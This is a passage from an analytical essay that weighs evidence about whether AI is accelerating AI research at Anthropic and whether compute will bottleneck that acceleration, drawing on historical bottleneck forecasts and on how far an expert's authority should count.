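F is total research effort, which combines compute and labour according to the constant-elasticity formula. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for parallel researchers getting in each other's way. As algorithms get better, proportional improvements get easier if φ is above 1 and harder if it is below 1. θ is a constant. Compute is fixed, but better algorithms let the lab run more AI researchers on the same chips.

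| Elasticity σ | Condition for explosive growth | With φ = 0.5, λ = 0.8 and equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.3, so growth explodes |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 | 0.9, so it doesn't |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5, so it doesn't |

The last column uses illustrative numbers. If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. Growth could then explode only if improvements got easier as algorithms got better, and in that case a constant number of human researchers would also have been enough to cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible. The middle row shows that growth can fail to explode even when the pace of research has no cap.

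The time each round of improvement takes also limits growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that growth can't approach infinity in a finite time unless the length of a round quickly approaches zero. If building a better AI researcher always took three months, there could be only four rounds a year, however much each one achieved, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

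Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, used the best current data to estimate in September that the loop had only a fifth to a tenth of the strength it would need to sustain itself, and that runaway acceleration would take even more. He cited diminishing returns, the rapidly growing resources needed to keep up the pace, and the absence of any sign of such acceleration. He expected very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. He also noted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be the next to do so.

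### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR was investigating the same question inside Anthropic when Naam's essay appeared. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked for eleven weeks, interviewing around fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

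The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index, which includes scores for unreleased models. METR compared the rise in scores since October 2025 with the rise between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Basis | Recent pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
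| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 1.4 could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The apparent trend also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos came out, with no lasting change in the rate.

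METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, that is much more than the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted for the year.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months. But METR wasn't sure of this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, takes the absence of obvious bottlenecks as a reason to think that the central finding is significant.

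The assessment has several limits. Its figures come from well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work may not have doubled. Anthropic's models were beginning to max out the benchmarks. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. AI could not yet make very important contributions to model training entirely by itself, so the assessment covers people working with AI, not what full automation would do.

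### Did research compute grow too?

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration but didn't account for the compute a lab uses to test ideas. If AI makes researchers much more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so the lab has a strong incentive to give them more compute.

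Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If research compute stays on its old trend, AI would have to make labour about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress. If research compute instead rises in proportion to labour productivity, doubling both is enough. About 55% of the combined gain then comes from labour and 45% from compute.

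Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives the resulting split of METR's 80% as 44 points for AI and 36 for research compute. The remaining 20% of the acceleration still has other causes. Barlark also repeats a remark by an employee METR interviewed, who reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

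These percentages depend on assumptions about Anthropic's behaviour. Tadepalli doesn't have figures for its research compute, so he infers the increase from what a sensible lab would do. He assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same as the last, but Anthropic would have to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers. Barlark reports his calculation that METR's 80% would be right if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute.

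How much credit AI should get is also partly a matter of definition. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made them more useful, the extra progress needed both the chips and the AI. But the objection matters a lot for the bottleneck debate, which is about what happens when compute can't grow. If Anthropic's research compute grew along with AI's help, METR did not observe progress under that constraint. Its 12-month outlook may also only mean that Anthropic expects to get more compute.

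### Was it AI at all?

nostalgebraist's suspicion that OpenAI and Anthropic each got the same boost from reinforcement learning, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, leads to a different objection. In 2024, nobody credited OpenAI's sudden improvement to AI coding agents, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. nostalgebraist asks why a similar jump at Anthropic a year later should need a different explanation.

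If the whole field had sped up twice, the best models would now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 when it included all developers is consistent with this account but doesn't confirm it.

METR partly agreed, since it thought causes other than AI had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. But it attributed most of the acceleration to AI by the time of its assessment, for reasons that Anthropic redacted.

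The two explanations imply different trends in 2027. If Anthropic got a late boost from reinforcement learning, its progress should follow a steeper but roughly straight line, as OpenAI's did. If AI is doing more and more of the research, and compute doesn't hold progress back, the line should keep getting steeper. One year of scores from one company is too little data to tell which explanation is right.

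### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI did double Anthropic's overall progress, its effect on the researchers must have been larger. Cotra (2026) estimates that effect in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms sped up, they must have improved more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because AI may not deserve all the credit.
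2. Algorithms come from labour and experiments. If both are equally important and the formula is Cobb-Douglas, the pace rises with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling it then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas faster. After several months of it, researchers need even more help to keep up the pace, perhaps 10 times in all.

The growth rates from Genewein and colleagues lead to a similar result for the first step. Training compute grows about 3.75-fold a year, and algorithms improve about threefold. For the combined growth rate to double while compute kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve about 3.2 times as fast as they do now.

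Cotra compares a tenfold gain to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than to having ten times as many employees. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this "serial labor acceleration". A company has a fourfold acceleration if it would be just as happy without AI but with technical staff who got four hours of work done in every hour, including in meetings. This is worth more than having four times as many staff, because more people would need to coordinate with each other.

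Anthropic employees informally estimate their own gain at about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. But people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them, and two rough estimates can agree by chance.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) also reports a pilot experiment on this kind of gain. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a model-training script, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment measures the gain from one model over another on a single, easily scored task, so it can't confirm a tenfold gain over working without AI. But random assignment makes the result more trustworthy than asking people how much faster they feel.

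Cotra's second step assumes ρ = 0, so her result can't be evidence that compute isn't a bottleneck. With equal weights and research compute on its old trend, other values of ρ give different answers:

| ρ | Labour needed to double the pace of algorithmic progress | Labour needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 times | 9 times |
| −0.2 | 4.5 times | 12 times |
| −0.4 | 5.2 times | 22 times |
| −1 | impossible | impossible |

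If algorithmic progress tripled without extra research compute, ρ would have to be above about −0.63, which would rule out the lower half of the range economists have estimated but not the manufacturing figure of −0.4. If Tadepalli is right that research compute grew too, even the lowest values remain possible.

### Back to Naam's claim

METR's findings count against one part of Naam's case, the claim that there was no sign of acceleration. A doubling isn't the runaway acceleration Naam was looking for, but it is more than one would expect from a very weak loop. Suppose human researchers alone would make one unit of progress, and each unit of progress improves AI enough to add r more units. The total is 1 + r + r² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1. A loop five to ten times too weak to sustain itself would have an r of 0.1 to 0.2, so AI would speed up progress by only 11% to 25%.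 METR's central estimate of the speed-up from AI is about 70%, well above that range, though this calculation is much simpler than Naam's model. A loop that weak would still be compatible with METR's lowest estimates, or with AI being responsible for a much smaller share of the acceleration.

The findings don't contradict the rest of his claim. In the same calculation, an r of 0.5 doubles the pace of progress and no more. A doubling could therefore be the most that a fairly weak feedback loop will ever achieve, or the first stage of one strong enough to keep accelerating. To find out which, one would have to see whether the pace keeps rising while research compute stays on its old trend.

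Davidson, who argued against the compute bottleneck in 2025, thinks METR's assessment counts against only the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. The assessment doesn't test the view he finds more plausible, that compute will cap progress at several times today's pace. It also doesn't test whether many new algorithms are only useful in larger models, in which case software progress could slow as soon as training runs stopped growing. Davidson still considers compute bottlenecks "very plausible" later on.

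## How often have claims like this been right?

The direct evidence on research compute is weak enough to support very different forecasts, so a forecaster can start from the base rate, the share of similar past claims that turned out to be true. Some well-known claims of a bottleneck held for decades, while others failed within a few years. Many of the people who made these claims correctly identified the obstacle but misjudged how long it would last.

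### Limits that held

In 1972, Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. The council published his survey and several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill blamed many of the field's disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets bigger. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking ahead four moves by each side means examining 35⁸, or more than two trillion, lines of play.

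The AI pioneer John McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning and that a "heuristic" usually means a device for reducing it. For example, chess programs can skip lines that a sensible opponent would never allow. If such a program always examines the best moves first, it needs to look at only about three million of the two trillion lines.

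Lighthill knew that heuristics worked, but he thought they depended on people supplying detailed knowledge of each problem. He reported a general view that nobody should expect systems that learn from a large body of knowledge across many fields to appear before 2000, and he declined to speculate about what might happen after that.

That forecast was right. Some scientists had written to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and a superhuman one by 2000, and they were wrong. McCarthy lost a £250 bet on computer chess in 1978, when the Scottish master David Levy won a match against the best program. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it relied on fast search and a great deal of chess knowledge supplied by people, the kind of specialised success Lighthill expected. He was too pessimistic about some narrower tasks. He thought machine recognition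 of handwriting was "completely out of reach", but banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s.

Lighthill's criticism damaged British funders' confidence in AI for almost a decade, which may have helped his forecast come true. But nobody in the United States or Japan built a general learning system before 2000 either. Researchers overcame the limit when neural networks began to learn their own heuristics. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a Go champion in 2016, used a network to suggest promising moves, so programmers didn't have to code that knowledge by hand.

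The limit on processors' clock speed, the number of basic cycles they complete per second, also held. Intel's fastest chips went from 0.033 gigahertz (billion cycles per second) in 1990 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling about every two years. In 2001, Pat Gelsinger of Intel warned that if the trend continued, chips would soon produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor. Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz chip in 2004, and two decades later the fastest desktop processors reach only about 6 gigahertz, instead of the several thousand they would have reached if the doubling had continued.

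The heat a chip produces is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. For decades, engineers kept the heat under control by lowering the voltage as transistors shrank. Around 2005 they could not lower it much further, because the transistors would have leaked too much current. Since a faster clock also tends to need a higher voltage, heat rises with roughly the cube of the speed.

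The same relation explains why chipmakers switched to several processor cores per chip. A core running at 80% speed produces 0.8³, or 51%, of the heat it would at full speed. Two such cores produce about as much heat as one at full speed but can do 1.6 times the work, provided the work can be split between them. If 40% of a program has to run in sequence, the two cores run it only 1.14 times as fast as the single core, by Amdahl's law.

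Someone who predicted in 2005 that clock speeds would stall would have been right for at least 20 years, but badly wrong to conclude that AI would stall too. Training a neural network consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which split well across thousands of cores. Deep learning took off in 2012 on graphics processors, which have many slow cores instead of a few fast ones.

### Limits that moved

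Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto silicon coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Since 1977, experts have repeatedly forecast the end of this method, optical lithography, because light cannot draw details much finer than its own wavelength. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traced what went wrong with these forecasts. They relied on a correct formula:

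smallest feature = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k depends on the chemicals and the manufacturing process. A wider aperture gives finer detail, but it also reduces the depth over which the image stays in focus, which is 0.5 × wavelength / aperture². In the early 1980s, manufacturers needed this depth to be three times the width of the smallest feature. With k at 1, that requires an aperture of at most 0.5/3, or about 0.167.

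Experts took this as the limit for lenses and thought that the shortest usable wavelength was about 0.24 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). The rest was arithmetic:

| Assumptions | Wavelength (microns) | Aperture | k | Smallest feature (microns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment of the late 1970s | 0.436 | 0.167 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Supposed final limit | 0.24 | 0.167 | 1 | 1.4 |
| With larger lenses | 0.24 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 |
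| With larger lenses and a better process | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

Nikon and Canon learned to make much larger lenses. Manufacturers learned to work with a depth of focus only as large as the smallest feature, which raised the permitted aperture to 0.5. Better chemicals and process control lowered k. The formula stayed true, but the experts had treated the performance of existing lenses, chemicals and factories as a physical limit.

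The expected successors, X-rays and electron beams, had bottlenecks too. IBM alone invested over a billion dollars in X-ray lithography, which needed fragile masks and very expensive sources. Supporters of electron beams hoped to process 30 wafers an hour when three an hour was considered good, according to the Chip History Center's *Lithography tool and competitive transition history*. Forecasters had compared the problems they expected the old technology to have with the performance they hoped to get from the new ones.

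When Henderson wrote, experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 microns and expected chips to reach it within three or four years. That forecast failed too. SemiWiki describes optical methods still in use for 14-nanometre chips. Extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, took over the finest layers around 2019, about 30 years after the first deadline. The obstacle was real, since the old method had become very cumbersome by then. Without the new light, making a five-nanometre chip might take as many as 100 steps, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine*.

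Jérôme Pesenti, then Facebook's head of AI, made a similar mistake about money in 2019. According to VentureBeat's *Facebook VP* (2019), he noted that the compute behind the leading systems had been growing tenfold a year and argued, correctly, that this could not continue. An experiment that cost $5 million in 2019 would have cost $500 billion by 2024 if its cost had grown tenfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

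Pesenti also thought that the cost of an experiment, then seven figures, would never reach nine or ten, because "nobody can afford that". He added that "at some point we're going to hit the wall" and that in many ways AI already had (Becker's Hospital Review, *Facebook VP*). But Epoch AI puts the cost of training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at $490 million. A rise from $5 million to $490 million in six years requires growth of only 2.1-fold a year. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest runs had been growing 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

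It's less clear whether any single training run has cost $1 billion. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected runs costing close to that much in 2024. Yet most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, or roughly $140 million of compute. A Cisco executive recently put the cost of a leading model at $3 billion to $5 billion, but that may include all the experiments before the final run. According to Epoch AI, only about a tenth of OpenAI's $5 billion of research compute in 2024 went into the final runs of released models.

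Pesenti was wrong about the ceiling mainly because AI started to earn money. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Developers also got more out of existing compute, as Pesenti had called for. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

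Compute is still scarce. According to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026), OpenAI dropped its Sora video model partly to free up compute, and Anthropic began metering use at peak hours. So far the shortage has hindered AI companies without stopping them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that a lack of money was unlikely to be the first thing to stop compute growth.

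### A wall without a date

Gary Marcus's claims are harder to score. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), he argued that making neural networks bigger was reaching its limits and that AI needed hybrid systems that combine networks with the explicit symbols and rules of ordinary software. He cited a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack, where a rule-based program beat the best deep learning entry by three to one.

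Many leading figures mocked the essay. Marcus recalled in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Sam Altman had wished for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". Yann LeCun joined in, though he later argued that language models were doomed.

Marcus defended the essay in early 2025, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*. He took labs' need for a new technique, reasoning at length, as confirmation that adding data and compute was not enough. He counted only one large general advance since 2022, GPT-4, and pointed out that models still made up facts and reasoned badly. He also argued that several companies had reached about the same level and were competing on price, as one would expect if scaling had reached its limit. He admitted that he hadn't foreseen how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, would work.

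At that time others shared his view of scaling. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the most influential advocate of scaling, had acknowledged a plateau a few months earlier, according to *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* OpenAI's pretraining loss was still falling at the time, though only slowly. In late 2026, the main claims stand as follows:

| Claim | Position in late 2026 |
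|---|---|
| Scaling laws are observations that may not last | True, but pretraining loss is still falling |
| Deep learning may already be near diminishing returns | Wrong for overall progress, which sped up from 2024 |
| Scaling alone will not produce general intelligence | Untested, because labs added other methods |
| Larger models falter on reasoning | Overtaken by models that reason at length and prove long-standing conjectures |
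| Larger models are no more truthful | Partly right, since models still invent facts |
| AI needs hybrids of networks and symbols | Partly right, depending on what counts as a hybrid |

Grok 4 offers some support for the third claim. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers attribute this to a lack of algorithmic improvements, which fits the view that size alone is not enough.

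Whether the last claim was right depends on what counts as a hybrid. In 2025, Marcus counted DeepSeek's R1 as partly a hybrid because fixed rules scored some of its answers during training. But the finished model is an ordinary neural network, and if that kind of training is enough, most recent advances in mathematics and programming would confirm his claim. Models that run software or send proofs to a checker are better examples because they use symbolic tools while they work, though a neural network still selects what to try. Epoch AI's card game and ARC Prize's puzzles showed that language models have also become good at unfamiliar games without the kind of built-in rules that won the NetHack contest.

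The essay gave no date or measure of progress. Its title proved wrong within about two years if read as a forecast that AI would slow down, but mostly right if read as a warning that labs would need more than bigger models.

### Why obstacles attract effort

The historian Thomas Hughes took the term "reverse salient" from military maps, where it means a section of the front that has fallen behind the rest. One of his examples is the direct current that Thomas Edison's first power stations supplied. At the low voltages customers could use, the wires lost too much energy as heat for stations to supply distant homes and businesses. Carrying the same power at ten times the voltage takes a tenth of the current and loses a hundredth as much energy in the same wires. Nobody had a practical way to raise and lower the voltage of direct current, but transformers could do it for alternating current.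 Engineers therefore got around the problem by switching to alternating current.

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg called bottlenecks "focusing devices" because they show inventors where an improvement would be worth most. In 18th-century Britain, the flying shuttle made weaving so fast that spinners couldn't supply enough yarn. This encouraged people to invent spinning machines, which made weaving the slow step and encouraged work on power looms.

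The worse a shortage gets, the more a company can earn by relieving it, and the more people work on it. A correct warning can therefore help remove the obstacle it describes sooner. Many forecasters identify a real obstacle and then overestimate how long it will last, partly because they don't yet know what solutions it will prompt.

Effort doesn't always succeed, however. Intel had every reason to achieve faster clock speeds and failed. Effort can also go into the wrong solution, as IBM's spending on X-ray lithography did. Before relying on effort to remove an obstacle, a forecaster should check that people are working on the part that is scarce. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, advanced packaging and memory limited the production of AI chips in 2025, so more processor factories would have helped little.

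### Optimists who were wrong

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference that people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. In March 2022, after that deadline, Marcus wrote that AI had not replaced a single radiologist. Hinton had identified a real strength of deep learning, but he treated reading images as if it were a radiologist's whole job. Even for that task, most systems work without the patient's history.

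Self-driving cars were late for a related reason. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* describes self-driving as a problem whose difficulties emerge gradually. Developers learn how a car handles rubbish blowing across the road only once it can stay in its lane, and how it behaves at the scene of a fire only after it has driven many miles. One driverless car got stuck in wet concrete, and pranksters confused others by putting traffic cones on their hoods. Sixteen years after a promising contest in 2007, the technology was still not ready for general use. Driverless taxis have since begun to carry paying passengers in several cities, so the optimists and many of the pessimists were wrong about the date.

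Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, object to judging new claims by how often sceptics have been wrong. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that deep learning researchers have proved so many sceptics wrong that they now dismiss new objections without examining them. The earlier barriers were technical, such as too little data and compute. They think that many of the later ones are partly social, such as defining what a system should predict or making it safe in a hospital, and that success against one kind of barrier is weak evidence of success against the other.

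A record of failed claims can't refute a new one, but it is still evidence about claims of the same kind, so a sceptic should explain why the new obstacle is different. Narayanan and Kapoor do this for predictions about people's lives, such as who will commit a crime, where complex methods barely beat simple statistics. They decline to do so for artificial general intelligence.

### Building a fair base rate

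The famous cases can't supply a base rate by themselves, because people remember claims that failed spectacularly and forget those that quietly came true. They are still useful for showing how much the scoring rule matters:

| Claim | Was the obstacle real? | Did it last as long as claimed? | Did it slow overall progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthill: no general learning systems before 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
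| Lithography: light will reach its limit in the 1980s | Yes | No | No |
| Gelsinger: heat will stop the rise in clock speeds | Yes | Yes | Partly, for work that can't be split |
| Pesenti: compute can't keep growing tenfold a year | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pesenti: no experiment will cost nine figures | Yes | No | No |
| Marcus: deep learning is hitting a wall | Partly | No date given | No |

If a partial success counts as half, these claims score 92% in the first column and 25% in the last. The last column is the relevant one for the full claim, because a bottleneck has to slow overall progress.

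A fairer count would choose cases by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out. For example, researchers could collect every article from a few technical magazines between 2010 and 2020 that named an obstacle to some technology. Before looking up outcomes, they would write down what each author predicted, by what date, and what would count as a partial success. They would give all articles without a date the same period, say five years. People who had no part in choosing the cases would then score them.

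They would also have to decide how to count repeated forecasts. If experts predict the end of a technology every year for 20 years and it ends in the twentieth, counting each forecast separately gives a success rate of 5%. Counting the obstacle only once gives 100%, but ignores the 19 false alarms. For a forecast about the next five years, it makes sense to count each obstacle once per five-year period, so these 20 years would give four cases, one of them a success.

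A small sample gives only a rough figure, even if it is fair. If one of six claims came true, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from less than 1% to 64%. If ten of 60 did, the interval narrows to about 8% to 29%. The cases also have to resemble the new claim. Lithography is a good comparison for a chip shortage, since both depend on many components that different firms can improve, but a poor one for an ability nobody knows how to build.

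### One obstacle or any obstacle

Such a base rate applies to a single named obstacle, and the chance that at least one of several slows progress is much higher. If five independent obstacles each have a 15% chance of slowing progress, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. Someone could therefore think each obstacle is unlikely to slow progress and still expect a slowdown, without contradiction.

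The total chance of a slowdown depends on how the obstacles are related. If either all five would slow progress or none would, for instance because they all depend on continued funding from investors, the chance is only 15%. If no two could slow progress together, it is 75%. An obstacle that nobody has named could also slow progress.

So the failures of Pesenti's and Marcus's forecasts are weak evidence that progress will continue, since something else could still stop it. A better way to estimate the chance of a slowdown from any cause is to look at how often technologies with similarly fast growth have slowed within a given number of years, whether or not anyone predicted the reason. That estimate limits how likely each separate obstacle can be. Someone who puts the chance of any slowdown at 20% can't consistently give five equally likely, independent obstacles more than about 4% each.

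## How much should the proposer's expertise count?

A base rate treats all claims of one kind alike, whoever makes them. But readers usually know something about the proposer's expertise, and when the argument is technical, that may be the easiest part to judge. Yann LeCun helped develop modern neural networks, which is a reason to take his formula for accumulating errors seriously. Still, anyone who follows the algebra can see that the formula assumes a model never recovers from a mistake, and his expertise doesn't make that assumption more plausible.

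### How an argument can make its author irrelevant

In his 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a man called Arthur who hears two surprising statements about rocks, one from a famous geologist and one from a fourteen-year-old delinquent. Knowing nothing else, Arthur gives the geologist's statement a 90% chance of being true and the boy's 10%. Then each presents a full technical case, and the two cases are equally good, with references that check out. If Arthur knows enough geology to follow both, the geologist now has at best a minor advantage.

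Knowing a proposer's credentials doesn't make the quality of their argument irrelevant. If one physicist argues well for a claim and another argues badly for a different one, learning that they have the same credentials doesn't change how much stronger the first argument is.

Yudkowsky's reasoning has three premises:

1. True claims tend to have better arguments in their favour than false ones.
2. Experts form their beliefs by examining those arguments.
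3. The reader has the whole argument that persuaded the expert and can judge how good it is.

Whether a claim is true affects how good the argument for it is, which affects whether an expert believes it. Someone who knows only that the expert believes the claim can infer that a good argument probably exists, and therefore that the claim is probably true. For someone who already knows how good the argument is, the expert's belief adds no further evidence. In symbols, P(true | argument, expert) = P(true | argument).

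The same thing happens with a sprinkler and a slippery pavement. Suppose the sprinkler runs for 10% of the night and the pavement is slippery for 90% of that time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows the sprinkler is running should put it at 90%, and learning that it is night doesn't change this estimate, because the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

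The best-known reply to Apple's puzzle paper was largely the work of an AI model, but anyone could find the error in the reply's main calculation with a line of arithmetic, so the authorship didn't matter on that point. This is even clearer for a proof that passes an independent checker, whether a famous mathematician, a student or a language model wrote it. However, the checker verifies only the theorem, and a reader still has to judge whether the theorem implies slower progress.

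### Arguments that a reader can only partly check

In the comments on *Argument Screens Off Authority*, the economist Robin Hanson objected to the third premise. He pointed out that people rarely present full technical cases to readers who can understand them, and that the arguments they do present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people usually give authority too much weight when they could partly evaluate the argument themselves.

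Other commenters doubted that readers can tell when they have understood an argument. One imagined a good high school student who checks a proof line by line and finds nothing wrong, and a mathematician who glances at it and calls it invalid. The mathematician is probably right. Another noted that a partial check may miss the single flaw that ruins an argument, and that popular cranks are often better than experts at persuading an audience that thinks it can follow everything.

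Another complaint was that the essay is circular, because it assumes that evidence shapes what authorities believe, when one could as easily assume that authorities decide what counts as evidence. Someone in the same thread answered this fairly well by pointing out that evidence often changes what experts believe but is never changed by it.

Yudkowsky accepted that expertise can still count after an expert has given their argument. A good expert is more likely to know about counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging how strong a step is may take intuitions that come from decades of work. On global warming, he wrote, there are so many separate observations that people who try to check all the evidence themselves will do worse than people who try to choose the right authority. Claims about AI bottlenecks can be similar, since a single claim may depend on chip packaging, training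 methods and investors' patience.

Some invented numbers show how much a partial check is worth. Suppose 20% of experts' arguments contain a fatal error, compared with 60% of novices' arguments. A reader checks each argument, catches some of the fatal errors, and never rejects a sound argument by mistake. The table gives the chance that an argument which passes the check is still fatally flawed:

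| Share of fatal errors the reader catches | Expert's argument | Novice's argument |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% |
| 40% | 13% | 47% |
| 95% | 1% | 7% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, 80 of every 100 arguments by experts are sound, and 12 of the 20 flawed ones pass the reader's check. The chance that a passing argument is flawed is therefore 12/92, or 13%, for experts and 36/76, or 47%, for novices. A reader who catches 40% of errors should still care a great deal about who wrote the argument. With a 95% catch rate, the difference shrinks to six percentage points, and it disappears only if the check is perfect.

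These figures assume that experts' errors are as easy to find as novices' errors, which is doubtful. Experts tend to avoid obvious mistakes, so the ones they make may be subtle. If the reader catches 95% of novices' fatal errors but only 70% of experts', an argument in which the reader finds no fatal error has a 7% chance of containing one whether a novice or an expert wrote it, and the author's credentials no longer help. So an expert's argument that looks right can deserve less extra trust than the expert's reputation suggests.

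If the reader finds a fatal flaw in the argument, the expert's belief may still be some evidence, because the expert may have reasons that the argument left out. It makes sense to ask for them. If the expert insists there are no other reasons, the belief loses most of its value as evidence.

### Choosing between experts

Often a reader can't check the decisive step and has to choose between experts who disagree. Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* whether a novice can make that choice rationally without becoming an expert. He compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight.

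Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use. Applied to a bottleneck claim, they look like this:

| Evidence | What to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments each side makes | Does each side answer the other's specific objections? | A practised debater can sound better informed |
| Agreement among other experts | Did they reach the same view separately? | Many may be repeating one influential person |
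| Ratings and credentials | Does the person's experience concern this obstacle? | Skill in one field may not carry over to another |
| Interests and biases | Who gains if people believe the claim? | Nearly everyone has some interest |
| Track record | Did the person's earlier dated forecasts come true? | Few people have made enough forecasts to score |

The first row covers two kinds of justification. Readers who can judge the premises and the reasoning have what Goldman calls direct justification. Those who can't may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. This is indirect justification, because it supports a conclusion about the subject only by supporting one about who knows more. Goldman also mentions quick, smooth replies as a possible but much weaker sign of knowledge, since people can rehearse them.

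Agreement counts for less when experts copy each other. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and each expert is right 70% of the time. One expert's support raises the probability that a claim is true to 70%. If three experts reach the same view independently, it rises to 93%. If two of them only repeat the third, it stays at 70%. Goldman's extreme example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so counting them adds no evidence. AI researchers are more independent than that, but they read the same papers and argue with the same colleagues, so a count of names will usually overstate the independent evidence.

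Track records can help because they turn a question that only experts can judge into one that anybody can. Goldman calls a statement "exoteric" if a novice can assess it, either immediately or later, and "esoteric" otherwise. Few people can judge an astronomer's calculations, but anyone can see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day. Novices could also check a claim that pretraining loss will fall less than half as fast in 2029 as it did in 2022–2025, if labs publish the figures.

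*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that philosophers should give up on the novice/expert problem, because novices will not reliably reach better-justified judgements about which expert is right. That may be too strong where a long public record exists, but it is a fair warning against forcing a choice. A reader who can't tell which expert is right can stay near the base rate.

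### What experience teaches

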